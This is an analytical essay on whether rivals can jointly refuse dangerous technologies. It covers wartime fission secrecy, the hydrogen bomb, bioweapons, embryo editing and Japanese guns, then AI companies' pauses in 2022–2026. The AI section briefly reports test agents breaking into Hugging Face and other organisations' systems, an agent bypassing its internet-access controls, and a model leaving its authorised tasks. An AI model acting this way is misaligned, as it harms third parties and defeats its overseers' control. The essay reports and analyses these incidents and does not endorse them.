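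The French gained little by publishing. They led Columbia by a few weeks, and when France fell in 1940, Joliot's collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski fled to England. The team's April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to approach their governments, which began to support research, and it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. The American atomic bomb project later arose from fear of a German bomb, so the failure to withhold publication helped create the danger that Szilard had wanted to avoid.

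Scientists returned to secrecy in stages. Those in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once the war began in September 1939, but those in the United States continued. Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940 and persuaded a few colleagues to do the same. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold another measurement, but kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request. German scientists later got that measurement wrong and abandoned a promising line of work as a result.

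In June 1940 an American journal published a revealing paper from Berkeley, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His committee, in which the government had no part, withheld the sensitive papers and promised their authors eventual publication with the original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission.

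Like the plan that had failed a year earlier, Breit's protected scientists' claims to priority. But Breit needed the consent of only one country's editors, and France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The physicists also gave up less by accepting censorship than they would have by refusing the technology, because they could keep working and the United States could build the bomb in secret.

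### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In response, several American scientists and politicians called for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, which they expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue it.

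None of the eight members present supported a crash programme, although they gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Their case did not depend on Soviet restraint. They wrote that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used such a bomb, existing American atomic bombs would be about as effective in reply. The same report called for more atomic weapons and greater efforts to adapt them for the battlefield, so the members expected the United States to stay well armed.

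The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought outsiders could very likely detect a test without any inspection, and that the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs. Fermi, who had resisted Szilard's secrecy in 1939, now wanted governments to give up an entire class of weapon.

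The Atomic Energy commissioners told President Truman, in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not themselves decide whether the country should develop the hydrogen bomb. They were split three to two against it. The military chiefs argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the final meeting lasted seven minutes. By his account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, his advisers nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

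Truman had asked whether the Soviet Union could build the hydrogen bomb, and his advisers' answer did not address whether it might agree not to. If the Joint Chiefs were right about the danger of being left behind, even a moderate chance of a Soviet programme was enough to justify his decision to continue work on the bomb. The scientists disagreed with them mainly about how great that danger was. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

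Truman did not break a collective refusal to build the hydrogen bomb, because none existed. German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist, reports in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996) that the Soviet government had ordered work on the weapon in June 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over American documents. Soviet leaders took the documents as evidence of a possible major advance, but the American work was theoretical, had low priority and had produced nothing practical.

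The dates in Goncharov's *Thermonuclear Milestones* also suggest that Truman's announcement sped up the Soviet effort. After a planning conference in June 1949, Lavrenti Beria, who supervised the project, made no new administrative decisions about the hydrogen bomb until the day Truman spoke. Within four days, a committee discussed how to advance the work, and a government resolution followed on 26 February. But Soviet scientists had finished their first atomic bomb only in August, so the programme might have accelerated anyway. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* notes that Soviet leaders needed no persuasion to build the weapon. Without the announcement, the Soviet Union would probably still have built the hydrogen bomb, but later.

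In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked how dangerous it would have been if the United States had followed its advisers and forgone the hydrogen bomb while the Soviet Union went ahead. The Soviet test of August 1953 would have alerted the Americans. That bomb was partly thermonuclear but probably less powerful than a purely atomic bomb the United States had tested in 1952. York assumed that an American crash programme would then have begun at once and taken about as long as the real one, or slightly less.

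| Course of events | First American test of a true hydrogen bomb | First Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have led by five months at most. Turning a tested design into a large stock of weapons takes years, and the United States had more production capacity. York concluded that even if the Soviet Union had unexpectedly developed the weapon first, the large American stock of atomic bombs would have kept the United States safe. He thought restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to a lasting agreement, but that the benefit was large enough to justify a small risk.

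The most probable case depends on how much the Soviet Union learned from the American tests. York thought the 1952 test had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and that its fallout might have helped them find it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the fallout may have revealed the essential secret. However, according to Goncharov, the physicist Andrei Sakharov had already written down the basic idea in January 1949. Sakharov did not return to it for five years, which suggests that Soviet scientists would at least have needed more time without an American example.

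York's argument also assumes that American scientists would have found the key design on schedule, although nobody could have planned when they would invent it. Better computers and several more years of related research would probably have helped. Bundy found York persuasive on the technical question but not on the political one, because any president who held back would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to break through. A leader may therefore defect to protect himself politically even when his country could safely wait.

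Bundy thought that Truman had chosen correctly between the two options he was given, but that nobody had shown him the third option of agreeing with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. Each country could have checked the other's compliance from outside its borders. Theoretical research could have continued, but neither side could have been sure that it had a working weapon without a test. Fermi and Rabi had almost proposed such an agreement, but there is no record that anyone asked them to elaborate. Secrecy limited the debate to a few people, and only the bomb's supporters lobbied. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, tried to stop the first test in 1952, but he got no further than the Secretary of State.

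A test ban would have depended on a very new detection system. According to Physics Today, the first Soviet atomic test might have remained secret if the Americans had not set up their long-range monitoring in time. Bundy argues only that neither government ever raised the possibility of a ban with the other, which is much easier to support than a claim that Stalin would have accepted one. The United States gained a three-year lead in tests from its decision, but no lasting monopoly.

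### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and saw little use for them in a country with nuclear arms. They also feared that American work would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force from 1975, committed every state that joined to give up the weapons and banned possession as well as use, but it had no system of inspection.

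The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior scientists, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Soviet planners wanted the weapons for an all-out war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments grew suspicious but got detailed confirmation only in 1989, when another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

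The United States did not resume its own offensive programme, and the treaty gained members. The most likely reason is that the breach did the other parties little harm. If American officials were right that the weapons had limited value, a second arsenal would have added almost nothing to what nuclear weapons already provided. The United States could then forgo the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, without having to trust it or threaten to build them too. But this was not a very hard test of the refusal, because firm proof of the violation arrived just as the Cold War was ending. The American government might have reacted differently if it had learned the full extent of the programme in 1980.

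### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means altering the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child and its descendants will inherit the change. By 2015 many laboratories had the necessary tools. The organisers of an international summit that year declared it irresponsible to proceed before scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad public agreement. This was a norm among scientists, backed by national laws that varied widely.

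In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He seems to have expected early criticism followed by fame, and had compared his work to the beginnings of in vitro fertilisation. He also appears to have believed he was doing good, so his case may be an example of the unilateralist's curse. Scientists around the world condemned him at once, pointing out that the girls had not needed the procedure, since there were established ways to prevent infection, and that he had not shown that the edits were complete or safe. His university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and China later made such experiments a specific crime.

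He Jiankui's defection did not set off a cascade. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he planned to edit embryos for implantation, but the Russian health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. The birth of the twins did not put other scientists at a disadvantage, so they had no need to copy He in self-defence. The threat of prison also made following him less appealing. Governments can imprison scientists in their own countries, but they have no similar power over each other.

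He Jiankui's poor results also helped, because they gave nobody a convincing product to imitate. Companies could change that. In May 2025 three international and American bodies representing gene therapy researchers and businesses called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Later that year two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to work towards heritable editing, and Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. Both said they would begin with research and need to establish safety before any pregnancy. American law in effect prevents the drug regulator from considering a clinical trial of heritable editing.

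A company that could sell a safe procedure would change incentives more than He Jiankui did. Clinics that held back might lose patients, and citizens of a country that banned the procedure might travel abroad for it. The absence of imitators after 2018 is therefore good evidence that others will forgo a condemned experiment, but weaker evidence that they would forgo a profitable service.

### Japan's retreat from firearms

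Refusal should be easiest for a country with no close rivals. The usual example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Portuguese traders had brought guns in 1543, and by 1575 guns could decide battles. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), as summarised by Kirkus Reviews (1979), argues that the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 and did without them for over two centuries, until an American naval squadron arrived. Perrin, a professor of English, took this as proof that a society could abandon a military technology.

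Japanese historians have largely rejected Perrin's account, as Enomoto reports, though most writing in English still relies on it. Guns never disappeared. Farmers kept large numbers of them to drive animals away from crops, and lords kept stocks in their armouries. A simpler explanation for the decline of guns in warfare is that the wars had ended. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it supported Perrin's wider claim that an economy could prosper without growth.

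The critics may have gone too far in one respect. Alexander Astroth, quoted in the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* by lupusyonderboy (2021), argues that firearms remained relevant despite the peace, and that the shogun's government deliberately ended their manufacture and improvement. This limited the regional lords, who might otherwise have challenged the government.

On that reading, a strong central authority imposed a partial refusal on its own subjects. Japan was an island country with no nearby enemy preparing to invade, so falling behind did it little harm for two hundred years. The danger became clear in 1853, when Commodore Perry's warships arrived from a country that had never been part of the refusal. Within a few years, the shogun and the lords were buying modern weapons. Perry's government gained access to Japanese ports, and Japan remained independent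 and caught up. The case shows how long military restraint can last without competition, but it is weak evidence about whether close rivals could do the same.

### What a handful of cases can support

A refusal that nobody breaks leaves few traces. Weart remarks that attempts to keep secrets are inherently hard to observe, and he could reconstruct the events of 1939 only because the physicists had kept their letters. Historians have much less evidence when a general declines to ask for a weapon or a scientist quietly drops an experiment. The historical record therefore probably makes refusal look more fragile than it is.

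Secret breaches also distort the record, by making refusals look more successful than they were. If Pasechnik and Alibek had stayed silent, the great powers might appear to have kept to the Biological Weapons Convention. Undisclosed programmes may have broken other refusals that now seem successful. It can also be hard to tell refusal from lack of interest, as in the argument over Japanese guns.

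Five cases are too few to estimate the risk of a decisive breach. The first use of gas at Ypres, the French publication, the American hydrogen bomb, the Soviet biological programme and He's experiment all failed to give anyone a permanent advantage. If each had had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, which was enough to make refusal unsustainable in the earlier example of repeated play, all five would still have failed about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even with a 45 per cent chance, all five would have failed about one time in twenty. These figures treat the cases as independent and typical of their kind, but the cases are neither. Some of the same physicists took part in both nuclear episodes, and the Geneva Protocol covered both gas and germs.

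The most consistent pattern is that defectors gained less of an advantage than they hoped for. Part of the explanation is the selection effect behind the unilateralist's curse, in which those who most overestimate a technology's value are the most likely to pursue it. Those who held back may have underrated the technology, but their judgement is rarely tested. Defectors also act before anyone knows the result. Bundy writes that Roosevelt ordered the atomic bomb because he wrongly feared what Hitler was doing, and no later discovery about the German programme could have changed that decision.

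## AI companies from 2022 to 2026: attempts at restraint among rivals

Historians waited decades for the documents behind most of the weapons cases, but outsiders can often date an AI company's breach of restraint to the day because the product goes on sale. AI companies also publish their reasons for holding back. Those reasons double as advertising, so the companies' actions deserve more weight than their statements.

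### Google's chatbots and the release of ChatGPT

In 2021 Google presented LaMDA, a conversational language model, but did not let the public use it. Its managers worried that a chatbot that invented facts would damage the company's reputation. A chatbot might also have drawn people away from search, where Google sells its advertising. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. The companies had no agreement to hold back, and Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022.

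OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported the following February that OpenAI's leaders had feared a rival would release a chatbot first, so the release was at least partly preemptive. They do not seem to have expected to gain much from it. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and developers could already buy access to similar models. Yet a million people signed up within five days. Unlike most of the historical defectors, OpenAI gained far more than it had hoped for.

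Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, according to The New York Times. The company announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it. Anthropic also began offering Claude that March, saying that the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

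The release of ChatGPT ended the restraint of two other companies in less than four months. Google had held back because it had more to lose and less to gain than a newcomer. That kind of restraint does not stop a competitor with no search business to protect, and once ChatGPT was popular, staying out became riskier than entering for Google too.

OpenAI's lead was valuable but not decisive. In September 2026, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. Anthropic had reached this position despite holding back its chatbot in 2022.

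### Policies that allow for a defector

The large developers have since written their own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and some of these rules cover what happens if a rival is less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

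Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's clause looks like a trigger strategy, but it is a poor deterrent because weaker safeguards at OpenAI would do almost no harm to the careless rival in particular while adding to the danger for everyone. The clause mainly protects OpenAI from being the only company put at a disadvantage by caution. The reasoning resembles the earlier calculation in which a second adopter adds less risk than the first. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead to a series of adjustments,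 each seeming small to the company making it.

Anthropic's condition suits a company far enough ahead to survive a rival's breach, much as Britain could safely watch events on the Continent after the Napoleonic Wars. But if all the leading companies followed the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause, even if they all preferred a joint pause to a race.

### The letter, the summer pauses and Amodei's plan

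In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) links a wave of such incidents to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it within hours.

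The letter did not stop any work. The AI Daily Brief noted the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves. A company can, without contradiction, want a rule that it would not follow alone, as Schelling's hockey player did.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Other research and the sale of existing models continued. OpenAI began a limited release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

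Fortune reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The two companies may have paused in response to each other, but both companies' agents had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Each therefore had a reason to pause even if its rival did not, so the timing is only weak evidence of reciprocity. Fortune describes the companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave.

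Pachocki wrote on 6 September that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns to "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* contrasts this with efforts to speed up AI development. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build self-improving AI, had raised $650 million, and OpenAI itself wanted a fully automated AI researcher within two years.

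Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published his own plan later that month. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

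1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so even the full plan is less strict than a refusal.

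Rivals matched the least demanding step, which was admitting outside evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support. By November Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, called OpenAI's version "somewhat embedded". Outside evaluators do not slow the companies down, but every later agreement would depend on them to detect a breach.

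### Obstacles in law and government

The second step, a joint promise to slow AI development, might violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. A company may still slow down on its own, say so publicly, and hope that others follow.

Antitrust law therefore prevents the companies from reassuring each other in the most direct way, by contract. They are left with something close to the non-binding messages in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where talk can prevent an arms race only if few players would arm whatever the others did. A law that binds all the companies would avoid the antitrust problem, because they would no longer need to agree among themselves.

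President Trump, who sees AI as a contest between nations, rejected a slowdown in September, as Alberto reports. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, treated Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance. On 29 September, however, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for companies that ignore it.

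Government opposition makes a treaty less likely and also makes it harder for a company to refuse alone. A company that slows down cannot count on the state to restrain its rivals, and a president who wants to win may favour the company that keeps going.

### OpenAI's September pause and its shelved model

In late September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools, after an agent in a training run bypassed the controls on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). A few days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks its users had authorised.

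This was a more serious sacrifice than the August pause because it included a product close to release, but it did not lead to a general halt. By 19 November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had released two new models. GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Fable on one broad index of capability and was three points behind it on another.

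OpenAI later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure, and outsiders cannot easily estimate one, since the company was level with its main rival again within two months. There is also no sign that its rivals sped up to exploit the pause. This may be because training a frontier model takes months, so a rival can do little in a few weeks beyond what it had already planned.

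### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had taken its most costly step so far by postponing pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model acquires its basic abilities from a vast amount of data. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

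Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (CNN, 2026). It had released Claude Fable 5.2 shortly before. Smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted this research would make up for some of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

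The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) gives a much shorter estimate from his group's model, in which delaying one pre-training run while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

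Lifland saw more value in a smaller item in the same essay, Anthropic's plan to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. If companies did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, then in his model full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

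If Anthropic's delay hurt its competitive position as little as Lifland's model suggests, the delay is weak evidence of how the company would act when restraint would put it at a serious disadvantage. Even a company that would race for a decisive lead could accept losing a few days.

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. It proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and a series of capability thresholds that a developer may cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. It announces no new delay. OpenAI also acknowledged the assurance problem, writing that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

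Its practical contribution was to publish its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI regards it as the closest thing to an IQ score for models. A shared measure would let everyone see when a company had reached a threshold. It would also show the runner-up how far behind it was, which can make a close race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

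Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that established companies design to keep out competitors. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the essay appeared, and UA.News asks who would benefit from regulation.

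The accusation is hard for outsiders to settle. Rules that require audits and waiting periods would burden a small newcomer more than Anthropic, and a leading company gains if everyone behind it has to slow down. But a company that wants to exclude competitors does not need to postpone its own model. A company can have both motives, and the stability of restraint depends mainly on whether it would follow the rules once they applied to it.

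### Should one company stop alone?

During the autumn a dispute broke out over whether a company that fears disaster should stop regardless of what its rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander named the position that it should SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and attacked it in *Against SURA* (2026). By his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, SURA holds that companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, that their employees should resign, and that a country sharing their view should restrict AI even if China does not.

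Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If neither is possible, he wants those companies to stay ahead, which he calls Plan C. In Vitalik Buterin's summary (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the careful companies widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerously powerful, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. If they all followed SURA instead, the lead would pass to companies that worry less.

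Whether that objection succeeds depends on the rivals' payoffs. If A stops for good and B believes it, B still races in the temptation case but stops in the fear case. Alexander therefore has to show that the remaining companies would race even if they were certain that A had stopped for good.

In his reply to Buterin, which Pace (2026) reproduces in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he writes that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally, or any country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. In both analogies, the enemy is certain not to follow. They therefore illustrate how bad it is to refuse alone, but not how likely it is that an AI company that refuses would be alone.

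Plan C also postpones the joint pause until a breach would be most tempting and hardest to punish. Companies that cannot agree to pause when a defector would gain a few months may find it harder to agree when a defector could gain a permanent lead. They would also need to know how close the others were, and a rival can hide a finished model. Even if the pause held, it might be too short. Alexander gives a very well-executed version of the plan at least a 90 per cent chance of working, but Oliver Habryka, who debated him, found it wild to expect a solution within a lead of 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks a very low risk would require many years of slowdown.

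Buterin objects that a rule should still work when everyone follows it. Under Plan C, people who trust themselves should accelerate so that less trustworthy people do not win, and every laboratory can reason this way. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such enmity between rivals reduces safety. This explains how well-meaning companies can end up in a race, but not how one of them could leave it safely.

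Mowshowitz accepts that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and researcher followed SURA in full. He argues more narrowly that one more researcher resigning, or one company stopping for a time, might help more than it hurts, because such acts alert the public and governments. There is some evidence that they alert the public. Alberto credits the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream in September. Governments have been slower to respond, as Trump's reaction showed.

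Pace shifts attention from the racers to outsiders. He imagines a drug cartel in Mexico that arms itself to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens that arms itself to overthrow the government before the cartel does and restore democracy later. A government that stops the cartel would be unlikely to reward the citizens. If outsiders can penalise every racer, including those with good intentions, they can lower T for all of them. But this requires a government willing to act, which is what SURA's supporters hope to create.

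*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes the version of a unilateral pause that best fits the theory. A leading company stops its research on new capabilities and moves those staff to safety and product work. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a common definition, and invites other companies to join. If they do not, it resumes the research.

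This is a trigger strategy. Suppose that the rival either pauses on the same terms or races throughout, and that a company whose pause fails goes back to racing after losing part of the period at stake, with no permanent damage. Using the payoffs of the two original tables, the confidence it needs before it starts is:

| Share of the period lost if the pause fails | Temptation case | Fear case |
|---|---|---|
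| 10% | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| All of it (the company never resumes) | None: racing always pays | 0.90 |

A short conditional pause is therefore worth trying even in a prisoner's dilemma, and even for a company that has little trust in its rivals. These figures assume one rival. If four rivals had to join, each deciding independently, the company would need about 75 per cent confidence in each to reach a threshold of 0.32 for all four.

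Irving acknowledges that his plan requires a company to decide whether to resume or stay paused on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence. If a company hesitates too long, its pause becomes the unconditional stop that Alexander criticises, but resuming at the first rumour leaves no time for rivals who were about to join. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has tried Irving's plan. In January, Anthropic tied its delay to its own security, not to whether OpenAI and Google also stopped, so their failure to match it did not test a conditional offer.

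Lifland recommends a similar sequence for the United States. It would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and would then move as slowly as it could without losing.

### How far ahead would a defector get?

The table rests on the assumption that a failed pause does no permanent damage. Whether this is true depends on how fast rivals can pull away, and the best evidence is the gap between American and Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese models were six to seven months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without a leader to follow.

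The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that compares the release dates of models of similar ability and finds an average gap of about seven months. The second builds on work by IFP, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which, based on past trends, should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to Epoch's figure.

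ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. A follower can also wait until training data become cheaper, and can read about or steal methods that others have proved, so ChinaTalk suspects that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

These numbers are rough. Evidence on distillation is scarce, and IFP relied partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so public release dates may understate the gap. ChinaTalk would add about two months for this, which its headline figures do not seem to include. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning from users. Anthropic claims to have cut the data that distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. But customers can still see the actions a model takes when it writes code, and China has a grey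 market in access to Claude.

If the estimate is about right, an American slowdown would reduce the lead by less than its critics fear, because the followers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk considers two forms of slowdown. The first, limiting computing power or the use of AI in research, would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. If 16 times the computing power adds 13 months to the lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so laboratories that halved their computing power would lose about three months. The second, holding finished models back for longer, might not reduce the lead at all, since Chinese companies would have to wait for them too.

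This supports a slowdown that covers all American companies, by law or by agreement. It gives less support to a company stopping alone, because its nearest rival is another American company only a few months away. A leading company that paused for half a year could lose first place, though it could still catch up by following the new leader.

Followers can catch up this way only if they can see the leader's work. A company that secretly broke a common pause, and used its new model only to build the next one, would leave rivals little to copy. Its lead could then grow towards the longer of ChinaTalk's two estimates before anyone else knew that the race had resumed. If AI is speeding up AI research as much as Amodei believes, a year of undisturbed work would also be worth more than any past one-year lead.
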